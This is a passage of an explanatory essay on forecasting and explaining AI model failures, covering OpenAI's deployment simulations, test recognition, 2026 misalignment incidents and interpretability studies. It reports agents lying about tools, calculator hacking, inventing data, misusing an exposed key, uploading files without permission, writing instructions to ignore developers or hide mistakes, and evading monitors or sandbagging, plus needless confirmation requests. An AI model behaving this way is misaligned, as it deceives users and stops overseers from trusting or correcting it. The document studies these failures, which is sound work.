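The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, programming with Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

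### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first is that each kind of misbehavior will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second is based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already relies on these conversations for launch decisions, but they cover only some kinds of prohibited content.

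Developers most want to know which problems are about to get much worse or better. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives these percentages.

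The 13 cases come from three launches, and only four of the cases involve GPT-5.4, the one model for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the results. Three of the six misses by the older method, Challenging Prompts, concern extremism. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so its failure rate there stayed at zero. That is a real weakness of the method, but the gap on the other topics was small: the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

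The researchers measured the error in each forecast rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. The median error factor across all three launches was 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
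|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive because it could not have been made from the previous model's record. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate.

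A median error of a factor of 1.5 is less impressive when compared with a simpler forecast. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a median of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in 5 of the 20 categories, compared with 7 for the simpler assumption, but it made the largest single error.

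### The claim that failed

Before looking at the data on GPT-5.4's use, the team preregistered its forecasts by publicly filing them, along with the claims it would test and the scoring method. The results did not support its main claim, that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates.

The registered score depends on how likely a forecast made the observed number of cases, so a miss on a common behavior counts more than an equally large miss on a rare one. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the large gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

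Williams and colleagues offer two reasons. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes "no change" a hard forecast to beat, and the simulation had a fixed bias that mattered most where rates had changed little. The simulation had a smaller error than the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

This defense is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows before a launch which rates will change, so a developer can't trust the simulation only for those rates. The comparison also favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category of the first group.

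The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, but they did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 it filed the forecasts reported above. These came too late to inform the decision to release the model, though according to the paper, no one on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

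After seeing the outcomes, the team found mistakes in the figures for both simpler methods. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favored the simulation. With the April forecasts as filed, the evidence that the simulation outperformed Challenging Prompts had looked very strong (p = 0.006). After the corrections it was borderline (p = 0.047), and the researchers write that this result should not count as confirmation.

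### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had searched the web. For example, a user might ask for the monthly payment on a loan, and the model would calculate it in the browser and present this as a search. The answer may be correct, but the user could believe that a web source supports it. OpenAI classifies this behavior as reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

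Calculator hacking provides the best evidence for the third step of the method, the search for unlisted misbehavior. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT conversations with these models, and the automated search found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran this simulation, and it was fairly common, so the result shows little about whether the search would find something rarer or subtler.

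The forecast for GPT-5.4 was far less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The problem became three times as common as with GPT-5.2, although the forecast implied that it would nearly disappear.

To find the source of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two parts:

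forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / real rate)

The forecast and the replay use the same model and software, so the first part of the error comes from using older conversations. The replay and real use involve the same model and kind of conversation, so the second part must come from the simulation's software. Suppose the forecast is 5, the replay gives 10 and the real rate is 40. The software made the replay's rate a quarter of the real one, and using older conversations halved it again, so the forecast is one eighth of the real rate.

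The simulation software caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since corrected this, but they don't report a forecast for a later ChatGPT release that would show whether the correction worked.

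As in the Claude Code cases, the same model behaved differently when the software around it changed. In the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week during one model's time in ChatGPT than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers conclude that they should have used the most recent conversations instead of a sample from a longer period.

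### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation can reveal a failure only if the failure occurs in the sample. If it occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that one conversation doesn't show it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *N* independent conversations all fail to show it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million gives 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10%.

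| How often the failure occurs | Chance in 200,000 conversations (%) | Chance in 1 million (%) | Chance in 30 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 200,000 | 63 | 99 | Over 99.9 |
| Once in 1 million | 18 | 63 | Over 99.9 |
| Once in 10 million | 2 | 10 | 95 |

OpenAI states that its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that appears only once may escape notice, and one case is too few to estimate a rate. When the team looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, it assumed that its search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. For ten cases to be reasonably certain, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 35,000, which would produce 20 cases on average. The search found no new kinds of misbehavior, but this result does not rule out rarer ones.

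These limits matter because people send the models so many messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages will occur about a hundred times in every billion. Some failures, such as giving detailed help with a weapon, could do great harm even if they happened only once.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to estimate some risks that have not yet appeared. A prompt that gets a safe reply today may still get a dangerous one in a small share of runs. A test that samples one reply per prompt may record only safe replies, but the probability of a dangerous reply differs from prompt to prompt, and the researchers can measure it.

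They measured this probability for each prompt in a small test set and looked at how it rose among the riskiest prompts. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. For large *n* it approximately follows a power law, with constants *C* and *k* that depend on the model and the behavior:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

In a made-up example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10^−8 probability of producing a dangerous reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent halves as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the probability will be 10^−2 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have recorded no failures.

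The researchers tested this method on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually calculated the model's probability of writing one specific harmful sentence, which let them measure very small probabilities without millions of runs. They fitted the curve to the ten riskiest prompts in each test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

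For a catastrophic risk, knowing the probability within a factor of ten is much better than not knowing it at all. But the method requires a tester to specify the dangerous output in advance, so it can't reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought of. It also assumes that future prompts will be of the same kind as those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for up to a thousand times as many prompts as were in the test set. They expect the curve to hold beyond that, but checking would take millions or billions of prompts.

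Williams and colleagues mention this work as one way to extend deployment simulation to rare failures. Another way is to oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Neither approach helps if a new model can do things that users of the old one never asked for.

### Models that recognize a test

Simulation is less effective for rare failures than tests that deliberately provoke a model, but models often recognize those tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its good results don't show how it will behave with users.

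Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also had another model search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it is graded or supervised.

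| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test (%) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |

The first column shows what the model can detect when asked, not what it thinks about while working. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The other columns are more worrying because they cover cases where the model raised the subject itself. A monitoring model also judged that metagaming often influenced GPT-5.2's decisions in the tests for scheming and reward hacking, but hardly ever in real use.

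The simulation comes close to real use on all three measures. Models explicitly mention tests less often in the simulation, which may be another sign that it isn't fully realistic. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that GPT models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more often in real use.

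When models recognize tests, it is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked. In 2025, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming, and covert actions in its tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognize tests might have affected the results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the outcome of alignment tests. According to a forum post by Ivanov, outside testers at Apollo Research cited it as one reason they could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

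Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem, but the grading still depends on the model's written reasoning. For instance, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, can reveal about misbehavior. The method would still be useful without the reasoning. In tests on older models and public conversations, the average error factor for dishonest and similar behavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when graders could not see the reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

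### Programming agents and outside auditors

Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent, using tools to work through a long task. It may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times. OpenAI can't restore all of those systems to their earlier state, and running an unreleased model on live ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A third model saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that date, earlier tool responses and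 read-only network services. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behavior.

The team also tested whether outsiders could use the method. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error factor was 2.44 with 100,000 of these conversations, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent ones. With the public data, the method identified the better of two models in 64% of comparisons. An independent auditor could therefore detect large differences between models, but would often be wrong about small ones.

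OpenAI has another way to find failures that are not on its list. It looks for real conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and has a model search them for the cause. OpenAI says these conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. The search works only after release, and it will tend to miss misbehavior that users enjoy or don't notice.

### What testing caught and missed in 2026

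During the summer of 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around its controls several times. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company acknowledged some of the incidents only after others had reported them. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduced rules for disclosing such behavior and described six cases.

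The cases came from training and internal use, and most involved long tasks with tools. When a task becomes too long, the model writes a summary for the copy of itself that will continue the work. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an agent that could not find historical data. In its summary, it proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. Another model used an access key exposed in public code, failed to get the data it needed, and made up the figures. In other cases, models uploaded files to public websites without permission.

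OpenAI's monitoring found these cases late. On July 18, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI didn't discover this until August 9. OpenAI took ten days to discover the use of the exposed key. It found only 27 summaries with such instructions and could not identify any reward that would explain them. Replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations would probably not have revealed them, because they were extremely rare and arose in a kind of long task that those conversations don't include.

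OpenAI warned that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave. It did report that 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions for the next copy to hide mistakes or misbehavior, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These are training rates, not production rates. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or safeguards, most of them not public. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

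Testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company announced the decision on September 28. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and, without asking, did things users hadn't authorized. The press accounts give no rates and don't mention whether deployment simulation played a part.

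Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and the risk that the model would carry on without permission.

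## What developers can and cannot explain about their models

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools by counting labeled replies. It did not need to know what happens inside the model when it tells such a lie, which developers usually don't know. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own models work.

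### What Amodei meant

Developers choose a model's architecture, the broad type of data it learns from and the training algorithm. The mechanisms that turn a prompt into a reply emerge during training, and developers understand them poorly. Amodei wrote that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake despite usually being accurate. He compared training to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener directs the growth but can't predict the exact shape.

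Amodei also called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is harder to defend. Clozapine is also a manufactured product, and researchers still cannot fully explain its most dangerous side effect. In a footnote, Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

The essay was partly advocacy for more research on interpretability, which explains a model's outputs from its internal computations, and Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from such research. But researchers at other organizations describe the situation in much the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other organizations, says that developers need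 to design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. One of its examples is a small model that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out only afterwards that the model used a method based on waves (a Fourier transform).

Opinion had not changed much by September 2026. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who says that developers are "sort of growing" a model instead of designing its specific behaviors. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work. Hubinger wrote that checking models for misalignment was becoming very hard and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones.

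### Who thinks the ignorance is overstated

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models whose logic nobody can see. The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an advocacy page written partly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, reports that two people who had backed the claim later said it was wrong. Carmack said he had not proofread the statement and called it "clearly incorrect". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded when pressed that it wasn't true.

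Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. LeCun's signature carries some weight because of his expertise, but signing someone else's statement doesn't explain his reasons. The page that reports this is not impartial. It estimates that interpretability is between a five-thousandth and a fiftieth of the way to where it needs to be, but presents this figure as a guess.

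A more defensible objection is that "we do not understand" covers several kinds of knowledge, and developers have some of them.

### Four meanings of "understand"

Suppose a model credits a scientist with a paper she didn't write. The table shows what each meaning of "understand" would require in this case.

| Meaning | Question about the invented paper | What developers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how the system was built | What training produced a model that invents papers? | The design of the training, but not everything in the data |
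| Predicting average behavior | How often will it invent papers next month? | Useful estimates for fairly common failures |
| Tracing an output to a cause | Why did it name this paper? | Partial explanations of some outputs |
| Guaranteeing the absence of a failure | Will it ever invent another? | No general guarantee |

Developers know every number in a model and every calculation the computer performs with it, but they don't know what each number means. According to Yudkowsky's page, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have said what each number in it meant. In practice, developers' knowledge of the training is also incomplete. For example, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data only when it went looking for them.

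Developers can predict average behavior from inputs and outputs alone, as OpenAI's forecasts showed. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the study of inputs and outputs "behavioral" interpretability and the study of what happens between them "mechanistic" interpretability.

Developers can guarantee some properties of the software around a model. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, removed the effect of batch size on a model's calculations. For the model's own behavior, developers offer judgments of risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes its pre-release tests, rated the company's most capable generally available model as posing "very low alignment risk". Outsiders can question how well the tests support such a rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier system card,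 argues that some of that card's verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, partly because the grading models came largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

### How Anthropic traced an invented answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the cause of invented answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A model's neurons, the small units of calculation in its layers, are hard to interpret because one neuron typically takes part in several unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore proceeded in four steps:

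1. They trained a replacement for the neurons, made of 30 million features. Like OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, many of them represent something a person can name.
2. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the next token. The result is a diagram of influences called an attribution graph.
3. They removed the features that had little effect and grouped the rest by meaning.
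4. They strengthened or suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph implied.

The graph is only a hypothesis, because the replacement copies the original model imperfectly, so the last step tests it. For example, when the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

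Invented answers begin with pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text plausibly. Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. Later training teaches the model to decline to answer in such cases. When asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku responded that it could find no definitive record of him.

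According to the graphs, the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the model replies to a user, and a name activates a group of "unknown name" features that strengthens the first group. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan's, "known answer" features suppress both groups and the model answers.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the "can't answer" signal starts at 10, the name's familiarity is subtracted from it, and the model declines if more than 5 remains. Batkin's familiarity is 0, so 10 remains and the model declines. Jordan's is 9, so 1 remains and the model answers. A name with a familiarity of 6 leaves 4, so the model answers even if it doesn't know the fact.

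Similarly, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who took part in the study, it declined to name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt. The model apparently treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer correctly.

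The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes expresses uncertainty |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Not enough to make the model decline |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
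| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually declines |

In the Karpathy case, removing the suspected mechanism removed the error, which is good evidence that the mechanism caused it. But the failure to make the model decline in the Jordan case doesn't fit the simple account. The researchers also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They studied only one invented paper in this way, so nobody knows what share of invented answers this mechanism accounts for.

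Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model. They say that even in the successful cases they published, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Similar methods can explain a brittle answer. In 2024, an example of language models saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 spread online. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration in which the research lab Transluce examined which parts of a small Llama model became active on this question. Some of the most active parts had earlier responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the result but pointed out that a programmer could have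 fixed such an error in a five-line program without any research.

### Whether written reasoning shows the cause

Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer takes much less effort than tracing features. That reasoning is useful evidence only if its steps match the computation that produced the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found cases where they didn't.

The researchers gave Haiku three calculations. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model computed the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one.

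In the remaining case, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. It had worked backward from the user's answer, although its written steps went from the cosine to the answer. The researchers tested this explanation by trying several hints. As it predicted, changing the hint changed the result here but not in the square-root problem. The researchers could not explain why the model used the hint at all, because their method doesn't trace what determines where the model directs its attention.

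Newer models write much longer reasoning, and developers rely on it to detect misbehavior. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper that called this way of monitoring models valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, 2026, reported that this monitoring had become less dependable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

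These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, so they don't show that Astra does this with ordinary users. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in seemingly unrelated text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But if those flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer of them partly because its reasoning reveals less.

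The decline may continue. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes text through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

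### Interpretability in checks before release

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes a model's hidden states in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the hidden state. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the researchers measure success as:

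share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions / variance of the hidden states)

Always returning the average hidden state would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A high score does not prove that a description is true, because the second copy may be able to recover the numbers from false text. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, such as phrases that never appeared in the conversation, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

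In one of these checks, the researchers edited a description suggesting that Opus 4.6, which was completing a couplet, planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own hidden states. The model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house" if the change was strong enough, but this kind of steering succeeded only about half the time.

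The method's most useful result for debugging came before Opus 4.6's release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but replies had not. Anthropic therefore found both a fault in training and a plausible account of the computation it had produced, which OpenAI did not do for the goblins.

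Anthropic now regularly uses interpretability in its tests. In its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, it used attribution graphs, features and models that answer questions about hidden states as "practical tools". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the sentence-writing method to check both Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

In an experiment described in the same post, an automated auditor usually failed to identify a hidden motive that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a version of Haiku 3.5, even when it used the new method. The motive was behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified it in 12–15% of attempts with the new method and in fewer than 3% without it. In his essay, Amodei set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027.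 The experiment is a demanding test of that goal, because the auditor had to find the underlying motive and not just notice that something was wrong.

The method also requires a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for each hidden state it describes. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical for reading every token of a long conversation or for monitoring training on a large scale.

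### Does prediction require an explanation?

Amodei connected the lack of explanations to a lack of predictions. Because developers don't understand a model's mechanisms, he argued, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions it might take and struggle to rule them out. Extended to failures in general, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model's failures come from mechanisms that training produced and nobody designed.
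2. Developers can't describe most of these mechanisms.
3. Nobody can predict when a system will fail without knowing the mechanism behind the failure.
4. Developers therefore can't predict when their models will fail.

The first premise is mostly true, although ordinary code caused the 2025 faults in Claude's serving software. Work by Sharkey and colleagues and the limited success of attribution graphs strongly support the second premise.

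Researchers can predict some of a model's errors without knowing the mechanism that produces them. McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's errors on ciphers from the task it was trained on, without looking inside it. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, astronomers predicted the positions of planets for a thousand years with epicycles, small circles added to larger ones, although planets don't move that way. A simpler mechanism also doesn't ensure better predictions. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that switching to a simpler design is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand a system.

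The best reply to the argument is that engineering and medicine often rely on measured failure rates. A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps until they break and set a replacement schedule without tracing every crack to its origin. Doctors monitor the blood of patients taking clozapine on the same basis. A company that knows its model invents one citation in 200 can check every citation before publishing, even if it doesn't know what causes the errors. Employers also judge people by their records, and Sharkey and colleagues note that nobody has a mechanistic account of how humans produce text either.

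This reply works for failures that are common enough to measure and conditions that stay roughly the same. Often neither is true of language models. Developers change the model every few months and the prompt around it more often, and OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking apparently failed mainly because the simulation ran on different software. Similarly, epicycles fitted to the known planets could not have predicted the path of a new comet.

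Models can also respond to being tested. Using its sentence-writing method, Anthropic found signs that Claude recognized a test on 26% of the problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of the runs of a test for destructive actions, where Claude never mentioned this in its written reasoning. It found such signs in less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages depend on the method's descriptions, which can be wrong, but the difference between tests and real use is large. Claude may still behave the same way in both settings. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi agrees with Anthropic that recognizing tests was not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will recognize them more often and mention it less.

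A thousand pumps also wear out at different times, whereas a prompt that reliably makes a model fail does so for every user. If that prompt becomes popular, a failure rate that looked tolerable in testing can rise suddenly.

A narrower version of Amodei's argument survives these objections. Without knowing the mechanism behind a failure, a developer can't tell how far its measured rate will carry over to new conditions. In the cosine experiment, tracing how Haiku used the hint let Lindsey and colleagues predict how its answer would respond to hints they had not yet tried. The familiar-name mechanism also suggests looking for more invented answers in questions about obscure details of well-known people.

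Explanations of this kind don't yet make up for the limits of testing when failures are rare and dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation. A developer worried about a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations may have too few conversations to measure it, and cannot rule it out by inspecting the model.
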